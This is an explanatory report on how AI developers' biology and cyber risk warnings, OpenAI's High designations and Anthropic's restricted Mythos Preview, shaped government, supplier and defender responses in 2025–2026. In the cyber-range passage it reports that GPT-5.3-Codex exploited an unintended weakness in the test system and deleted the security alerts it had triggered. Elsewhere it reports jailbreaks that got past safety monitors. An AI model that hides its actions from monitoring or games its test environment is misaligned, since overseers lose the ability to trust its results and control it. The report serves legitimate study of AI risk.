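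Most of this work was at an early stage when OpenAI announced it. Fourth Eon said it was excited to test GPT-Rosalind, Livermore was examining what AI tools could do, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build the model into its software. None of them reported a finished product or a measured improvement. Livermore and the vaccine coalition were pursuing these goals independently of GPT-Rosalind, though it may speed up their research.

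In June 2026, OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a plan covering trusted access, medical countermeasures, early warning, emergency response and evaluation. It asked governments to fund testing facilities, support manufacturing and identify the most important threats. OpenAI set no budget or deadlines for itself or for governments, but it proposed judging the plan by whether institutions become stronger and responses faster.

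Rosalind Biodefense is real preparation by a developer, and its link to the forecasts is unusually direct because OpenAI produced both. It also benefits OpenAI commercially by bringing it users and goodwill in government. The model cannot replace the staff and laboratories it is meant to help, and in the United States some of those staff had already gone. OpenAI acknowledges in the plan that biological defence is not only a technology problem.

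### Money, staff and everyday practice

At the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that at times nobody there worked solely on the subject. Temporary replacements included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little biosecurity expertise. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

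The White House removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office. It revived the office in spring 2026 in response to the spread of Ebola in Africa, after more than a year of warnings about AI had not prompted it to do so.

Spending did not rise in response to the warnings either. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that federal biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. Paul Friedrichs, who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared. He is hardly neutral, since his former office was among those affected, but the staffing and budget figures support his claim. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the council, thought the worst possibilities were still some way off and that there was time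 to prepare. Her view is a reason to use that time and does not justify cutting staff.

Some defensive work was under way at the Pentagon, where a former leader of Operation Warp Speed, the COVID vaccine programme, was involved in efforts to use AI to develop medical defences faster, including by analysing billions of variations on antibodies. But AI's role in this work was to improve medicines, and nothing in the available accounts links the work to the developers' forecasts.

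The Department of Homeland Security was still exploring new ways to detect pathogens. Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, reported that the department was having to rethink how it detects biological agents because of emerging technologies. But it also had an older reason to do so, because BioWatch, its system for detecting biological attacks in cities, has long produced false alarms by reacting to harmless natural microbes. A government audit found in 2021 that the department was already looking for a replacement.

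Academic proposals for better detection also draw on experience that has little to do with AI. The chapter on detection in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID pandemic as a test that existing monitoring systems failed.

DNA suppliers changed their practices more, though unevenly. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening software missed, then patching the gaps. The patches responded directly to an AI capability and improved a working defence. But the researchers had found the problem themselves, and it came from specialised design tools rather than the chatbots that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about.

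A better screening tool helps only where suppliers use it. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, though others may screen without saying so. Large companies, including China's BGI, have committed to the industry consortium's standards even where their governments do not require them to.

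Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, has set a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and nine-tenths of those caught a particular dangerous order, the chance of catching it would be 72% (0.8 × 0.9) if the customer picked a supplier at random, but zero if the customer knew which suppliers did not screen. Sentinel therefore also wants policies to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax. That may be difficult under the November policy, because researchers have to know which suppliers the government has certified, and outsiders may be able to work out which it has not.

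Sentinel is also the best example of an independent body that changed its plans because of what AI models could do. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) explains that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate, and cites SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also points to new laboratory techniques that make it easier to assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA. In response, Sentinel is supporting screening of shorter sequences and software that is harder for AI to evade. It has also hired Alexanian to lead its work on DNA security and started a programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens.

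These changes in staff and priorities go beyond anything in NTI's first response to ChatGPT agent. Their immediate cause was outside testing of specific abilities. Sentinel learned more from this testing about what to fix than it could have from a general announcement that a model was High. The effort is still small. Sentinel believes nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, even though the November policy depends partly on those machines rejecting dangerous jobs.

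Government agencies had less reason than the developers to adjust their plans when a model reached a threshold. US officials worked to deadlines set by executive orders, and those deadlines did not change when Anthropic activated ASL-3 or OpenAI made its first High designation. In October 2026, Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards were not enough and that AI biosecurity needed clear triggers for action before a crisis.

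## November 2025 to February 2026: OpenAI's forecast of High cyber capability

OpenAI first forecast High cyber capability on 18 November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) placed the model below High but said OpenAI expected others to cross the threshold "in the near future", the phrase the company had used about biology in February 2025. OpenAI repeated the warning three times before 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

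| Date | Warning | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Models will cross the threshold in the near future | 79 |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI is planning as though each new model could be High | 57 |
| 18 December 2025 | The November forecast again, with the release of GPT-5.2-Codex | 49 |
| 23 January 2026 | OpenAI will reach High "soon" | 13 |

OpenAI's December post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), was the easiest to notice, but it was worded less strongly than the system card. OpenAI described its preparations but did not say how likely a High model was. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported this as a firmer prediction, but noted that OpenAI had not said when such a model would arrive or what kind it would be.

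Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to giving a date. On 23 January he wrote on X that new Codex products would come out over the next month and that OpenAI would soon reach High, according to VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement*. A company that started preparing that day had less than two weeks before OpenAI reached High.

Even with 79 days' notice, a security team probably could not get a new annual budget or replace an old system. The November warning gave no date, so its readers could not tell whether they had 79 days or a year.

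### What High means in cybersecurity

In its December post, OpenAI counted a model as having High cyber capability if it could create exploits that work remotely against zero-days in well-protected systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to attack a system. OpenAI also counted a model as High if it could "meaningfully assist" people in breaking into companies or industrial sites, provided the intrusions were complex, hard to detect and meant to have real-world effects.

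OpenAI's official definition, in its Preparedness Framework, is that a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI repeats this definition in its system cards. For example, the model could automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

The main difference is that the post counts assistance, whereas the framework emphasises automation and scale. Suppose a criminal group can attempt 20 intrusions a year and one succeeds. A model that helped the group plan better might double its success rate, giving two successful intrusions a year. A model that ran 2,000 attempts by itself, at the original success rate, would give 100. The second model clearly fits the framework's definition. The first might count as High only under the post's wording, if the intrusions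 were complex and stealthy enough.

The post is stricter than the framework in another respect. The framework does not require zero-days at the High level and mentions them only at the Critical level, where a model can produce working exploits for many hardened systems without human help.

A security team that read the post could therefore prepare for expert intruders who are hard to detect, while one that read the framework could prepare for many more attacks of a familiar kind, for which faster patching might matter more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the framework's threshold "pretty vague". OpenAI used the framework's wording when it made its February decision.

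### The rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's main evidence in December was a jump in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In these exercises, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag". By November, OpenAI was focusing on challenges that it judged to need professional-level skills.

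OpenAI's scoring was generous. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported how often a model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). This measure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but much less so to one who gets a single chance.

OpenAI had explained the exercises' other limits in its February 2025 safety report on deep research. Each exercise gives the model one well-defined task and a hint, and is known in advance to contain a flaw. The route to the flag is straightforward, and mistakes have little or no consequence. In a real operation, an attacker has to link several flaws over a long sequence of steps, avoid defences, use what they learn about the target and work out which weaknesses matter. OpenAI concluded that most exercises each tested only a small part of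 one of these skills.

Much of the later rise came from models' ability to work for longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use "compaction", which lets a model continue coherently after it has filled its working memory, so it could try many more approaches before losing track. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that this ability was the main reason for the warning. He also said that attacks relying on such persistence would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment, but many organisations have nobody monitoring their networks.

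Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The newer model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Irregular did not have time to make full use of compaction, which may explain why its results differ from OpenAI's. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that the danger nearly tripled along with OpenAI's scores.

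### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI had studied earlier cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently enough to expand the operation or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and set a threshold for each test. A model had to reach all three thresholds before OpenAI would consider that it might have High cyber capability.

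GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex both fell short on consistency. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explained that a pattern of even occasional mistakes was incompatible with large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: capture-the-flag | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |
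| OpenAI: CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: cyber range, attacks on simulated networks | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attack simulation | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading defences | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: multi-stage scenarios | None solved | None solved |

OpenAI used CVE-Bench to test consistency. Models had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the code, and OpenAI gave them three attempts at each of 34 challenges. With 102 attempts, the gap between 87% and 90% amounts to about three successes, and OpenAI called the two models' results comparable. OpenAI does not publish the threshold, but the new model seems to have crossed it with a very small improvement.

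The cyber range results are better evidence of a real advance. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex and nine for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one scenario, it worked out without help that it needed to analyse a program to find a way in. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them key details. In another, it set off security alerts, found an unintended weakness in the test system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed that weakness, the model could not complete the scenario.

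The model still needed only one success in 16 trials to pass on the range. The simulated networks were also less cluttered than real ones and did not represent a hardened target with active monitoring. The scenarios the model failed included the one that most directly tested whether it could avoid detection, which fits Matin's claim that a well-defended company would notice this kind of attack.

Irregular's results were mixed again. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53% in the three categories for which Irregular reported percentages, equalling or beating GPT-5.3-Codex in each. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the difference between a High model and the one before it was less clear than OpenAI's tests implied.

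OpenAI also published inconsistent capture-the-flag results. The system card reported no material change from GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gave scores of 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI did not explain the difference. The 67.4% is also below the 76% it had reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though in December it had called GPT-5.2-Codex its strongest model on these exercises. The published scores therefore should not be treated as a single trend.

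The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open- and closed-source programs. The model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This shows that its abilities extended beyond exercises to real software, but not that it could have automated the work, because CAISI's own cyber specialists took part.

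OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability and that it was designating the model High because it could not rule this out. The designation was therefore precautionary, like those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in biology. It had a stronger basis, though, because OpenAI had withheld it from models that missed any of its three thresholds and applied it to the first model that passed them all.

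As with biology, the public heard a firmer claim. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

### What the release made available

OpenAI released the model to all paying ChatGPT users on the day it announced the designation. It delayed access through its API, which developers use to build a model into their own software and run it automatically at scale. Logged-in users could use the advanced cyber abilities by default, but OpenAI required people who frequently did high-risk work to verify their identity. It relied on refusal training and monitoring, as it had for biology, and also sent some risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

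On a set of difficult examples, the main monitor caught 88.8% of the model's dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms in order to catch more misuse. Some of these false alarms affected legitimate security researchers, whose work often looks like an attack.

Testers also got past the monitor. Red-teamers working for OpenAI found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI still released the model, again relying on account monitoring and bans to stop anyone who found a jailbreak. Defenders could not assume that these safeguards would stop skilled attackers for long.

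OpenAI also narrowed one of its requirements on the day the threshold first applied. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, when the company uses a High cyber model widely internally. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. This reading is defensible, because the framework's description of the risk mentions both capabilities together. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for such independence, so outsiders had no good way to check whether the requirement applied.

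### What OpenAI offered defenders

Under the framework, OpenAI should contribute to better defensive tools and policies once a model is High in cybersecurity. The framework has no such provision for High capability in biology. OpenAI announced four main efforts, which began at different times.

| Effort | What it offered | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | An AI agent that searches code for flaws and proposes fixes | Private beta from 30 October 2025 |
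| Trusted access | Advanced cyber abilities for vetted defenders | Invite-only pilot announced 18 December 2025; wider programme from 5 February 2026 |
| API credits | $10 million for defensive work | Announced 5 February 2026 |
| Frontier Risk Council | Advice to OpenAI from experienced defenders | Promised 10 December 2025, without a start date |

Only Aardvark predated the first forecast. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils Aardvark, an autonomous GPT-5 agent built to hunt software vulnerabilities* (2025) reported its launch 19 days before the November system card. The tool reads a project's code, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment and suggests a patch for a person to review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it found 92% of the known and deliberately inserted flaws in a set of test projects. It had also found flaws in open-source software, and ten of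 those flaws had entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Aardvark gave some defenders a useful head start, but only selected partners could join the beta. OpenAI also planned free scans for some non-commercial open-source projects. On 6 March 2026, a month after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and began offering it to business and education customers.

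Most defenders got trusted access no earlier than everyone else got the new model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI invited security professionals to express interest in a pilot offering upcoming capabilities and more permissive models, but it did not say how many had joined. The wider programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released. It helped legitimate testers avoid being blocked, and had a further invite-only tier for those who needed more. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in April, instead gave selected defenders a model that the public could not use.

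On 17 April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that OpenAI had named the first participating organisations. GPT-5.3-Codex had been out for ten weeks by then.

The $10 million in credits was ten times the size of the $1 million grant programme that OpenAI started in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) sought teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Credits pay only for OpenAI's models, so they can help a maintainer find more bugs but can't pay someone to fix them. Recipients also could not initially spend them on GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had not yet opened it to API users.

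OpenAI wanted the Frontier Risk Council to advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. It promised more details soon, but did not mention the council when it announced GPT-5.3-Codex or Trusted Access for Cyber.

This order of events matched OpenAI's stated plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reported that Altman intended to start with restrictions on misuse and move over time towards helping people fix vulnerabilities. In the February system card, OpenAI described its support for defenders as "nascent" and predicted that powerful cyber abilities would spread rapidly. If that prediction was right, helping people fix vulnerabilities would matter more than restricting misuse, but it was the slower part of the plan.

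### First reactions from the security field

In an early reaction to the December warning, Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security firm ThreatAware, told Infosecurity Magazine that the warning showed the need to focus on basic protections (*OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*).

This was sensible advice. Basic protections usually include installing patches promptly, limiting access to important systems and watching for unusual activity. They work against human attackers as well as AI, and OpenAI's tests suggested that its models still struggled to avoid detection. But organisations had heard the same advice for years. If AI lets attackers find and use flaws faster, a company that keeps patching at its old speed becomes less safe, even though it follows the advice.

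Abbott's comment shows that the warning had reached the industry, but neither it nor OpenAI's announcements up to February 2026 identify an outside organisation that had responded to the forecast by increasing its security budget, patching faster or revising its plans. Some may have done so without disclosing it, since companies seldom publish their patching times or explain their security budgets.

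OpenAI gave two government bodies access to GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. CAISI looked for bugs that developers could fix, and the UK institute tested the safeguards. Their work was useful preparation, but both had already been testing earlier OpenAI models, so it is weak evidence that the public warnings changed either body's plans.

The clearest example of defenders using the new abilities began with a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, rather than with OpenAI's forecast. In early December, just after the flaw came to light, Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, was studying it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had already released and rated below High, and other coding agents. Simple requests failed, so he guided the model through standard security methods, and within a week this led him to previously unknown flaws. React's maintainers published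 three vulnerabilities on 11 December, the day after OpenAI's post.

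## April to July 2026: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

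The 2025 warnings were about future models that few people outside the companies could examine, and defenders had to work out how to respond. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, already existed, and the defenders Anthropic had chosen could use it. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), no major AI developer had withheld a model like this since OpenAI briefly held back GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic still published its test results in a 244-page report. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company had never done this for a model it was not making commercially available.

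Some signs of the advance had appeared earlier. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, pointed out that models had shown sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025 and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026.

### Who received the model

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Most of the launch partners make software or equipment that many others depend on, so one fix can protect everyone who installs it.

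Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, ten times what OpenAI had offered defenders in February. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Unlike the credits, this money could be used to pay people, who soon proved scarcer than credits. Partners also got a real head start, which most users of OpenAI's trusted access programme did not.

### More flaws than maintainers could fix

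By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed.

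Anthropic published more about open-source software, where it had scanned over 1,000 projects itself. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious, so the model tended to overrate severity. If the rest were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed it.

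Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figures to an open-source security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
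| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and released 532 more fixes, or about one for every six or seven reports. The number of reported flaws without a known fix nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. They include flaws found by other Claude models, and many minor ones that a maintainer might reasonably leave unfixed. Anthropic also misses some unannounced fixes. In May, it pointed out that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before the details become public. By November, the May reports were more than five months old, so that explanation is weaker for the November figures.

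Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor-quality bug reports written by AI. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Other maintainers asked for findings straight away, without an outside check. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this check, warning that some might be false alarms. Checking was also slow. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by then, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of them.

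Companies that fixed their own code did not have to persuade anyone outside the company to read a report, and they moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This suggests that a team with enough staff and control over its own software could fix many vulnerabilities without Mythos.

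### How large the advance was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and no catastrophe followed. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills.

The evidence of a leap was strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the ability to develop exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics had some grounds, because some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a stronger version.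 Many of the tests had also become too easy to separate the two models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving". The stronger version later became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that every other model had failed. It completed that one in three of ten attempts.

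It was much less clear that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

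Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Cloudflare and Mozilla got better results, but neither result came from a controlled comparison with equal spending.

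Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in searching for flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check reports. The review also implied that defenders outside Glasswing could start searching their own code with models already on sale. They had less time to wait for a fix, because Mythos Preview had improved most at turning a known flaw into an attack.

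### What officials, banks and security teams did

The same day, 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank was already a Glasswing partner. It also reported that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, which helps explain why they reacted so quickly.

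This was the clearest case until then of officials acting on a developer's warning, since they named the model and acted within hours. But only the largest banks attended the meeting, and the public did not hear about it until two days later. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* used the private briefing to argue for a set procedure for such meetings.

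Other governments followed within weeks. Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives on 10 April. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, issued guidance for senior leaders and network defenders dated 23 April, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). It cited Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview as raising the question of what such models meant for them, and recommended that organisations review their existing protections. On 1 May, Britain's cyber agency told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates as AI tools uncover old flaws (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*).

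On 15 May, the FCA, which regulates UK financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that current models could do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to ensure their boards understood the risk, fix vulnerabilities more quickly, and account for the added risk from systems that suppliers no longer support. The statement did not mention Mythos, but Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had named it as a major cyber risk in April. The authorities added that they were not introducing new expectations.

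On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. By comparison, the White House took 18 months to replace its rules on synthetic DNA. The executive order set up, among other things, a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with officials as they developed the approach in the order.

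When these officials named a particular cause, they cited Mythos rather than the forecasts OpenAI had been making since November 2025. A finished model that could attack familiar software evidently got their attention more than a prediction had.

It is harder to tell what the banks did. Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo declined to comment, and the reports of the meetings do not mention new budgets or faster patching. One unnamed partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The evidence is better for software companies. According to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, Microsoft expected its monthly patch totals to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Many partners had also begun using the model to write fixes and check new code before release.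 Most of these changes in daily work followed directly from having the model.

### Unauthorised users and the White House's objection

Anthropic's access controls failed on the first day. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on 7 April. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

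The reports do not suggest that the group copied the model, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But Glasswing was supposed to restrict the model to defenders, and people with worse intentions might have gained access the same way. Adding partners also increases the number of staff and contractors who could leak access.

By late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 120. The White House objected, partly on security grounds. Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing down the government's own work, Lowenkron and Anderson reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported that the administration was negotiating to use Mythos in federal agencies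 while also trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That dispute began when the company refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

Anthropic went ahead with the expansion, though the objection may have delayed it. On 2 June, after consulting the government, it announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many came from industries largely missing from the first group, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

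### Nine weeks to general release

In the same post, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast was more useful than most earlier ones because a security team could use it to set a deadline.

However, the post gave little indication of what Anthropic itself would soon do. The company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

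The original partners therefore had 63 days between getting Mythos Preview and the public release of a comparable model. The new partners, including the water and power companies, had at most seven days, and they had to pass a security review before they could start. The customary disclosure period is 90 days, longer than either group had. Under that custom, a maintainer who received a report on 7 April could have taken until 6 July to fix the flaw, nearly four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

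The release withheld the model's full capability from attackers as long as the safeguards held. When classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Glasswing partners could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

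### The Commerce Department's restriction

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a US government export control order barring all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SecureBio writes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

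The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that holding every developer to this standard would halt almost all releases of advanced models. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration.

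If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but officials eventually accepted its safeguards. On 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted by Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after reassessing the risk of the models reaching the wrong people. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick described the talks as a way to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

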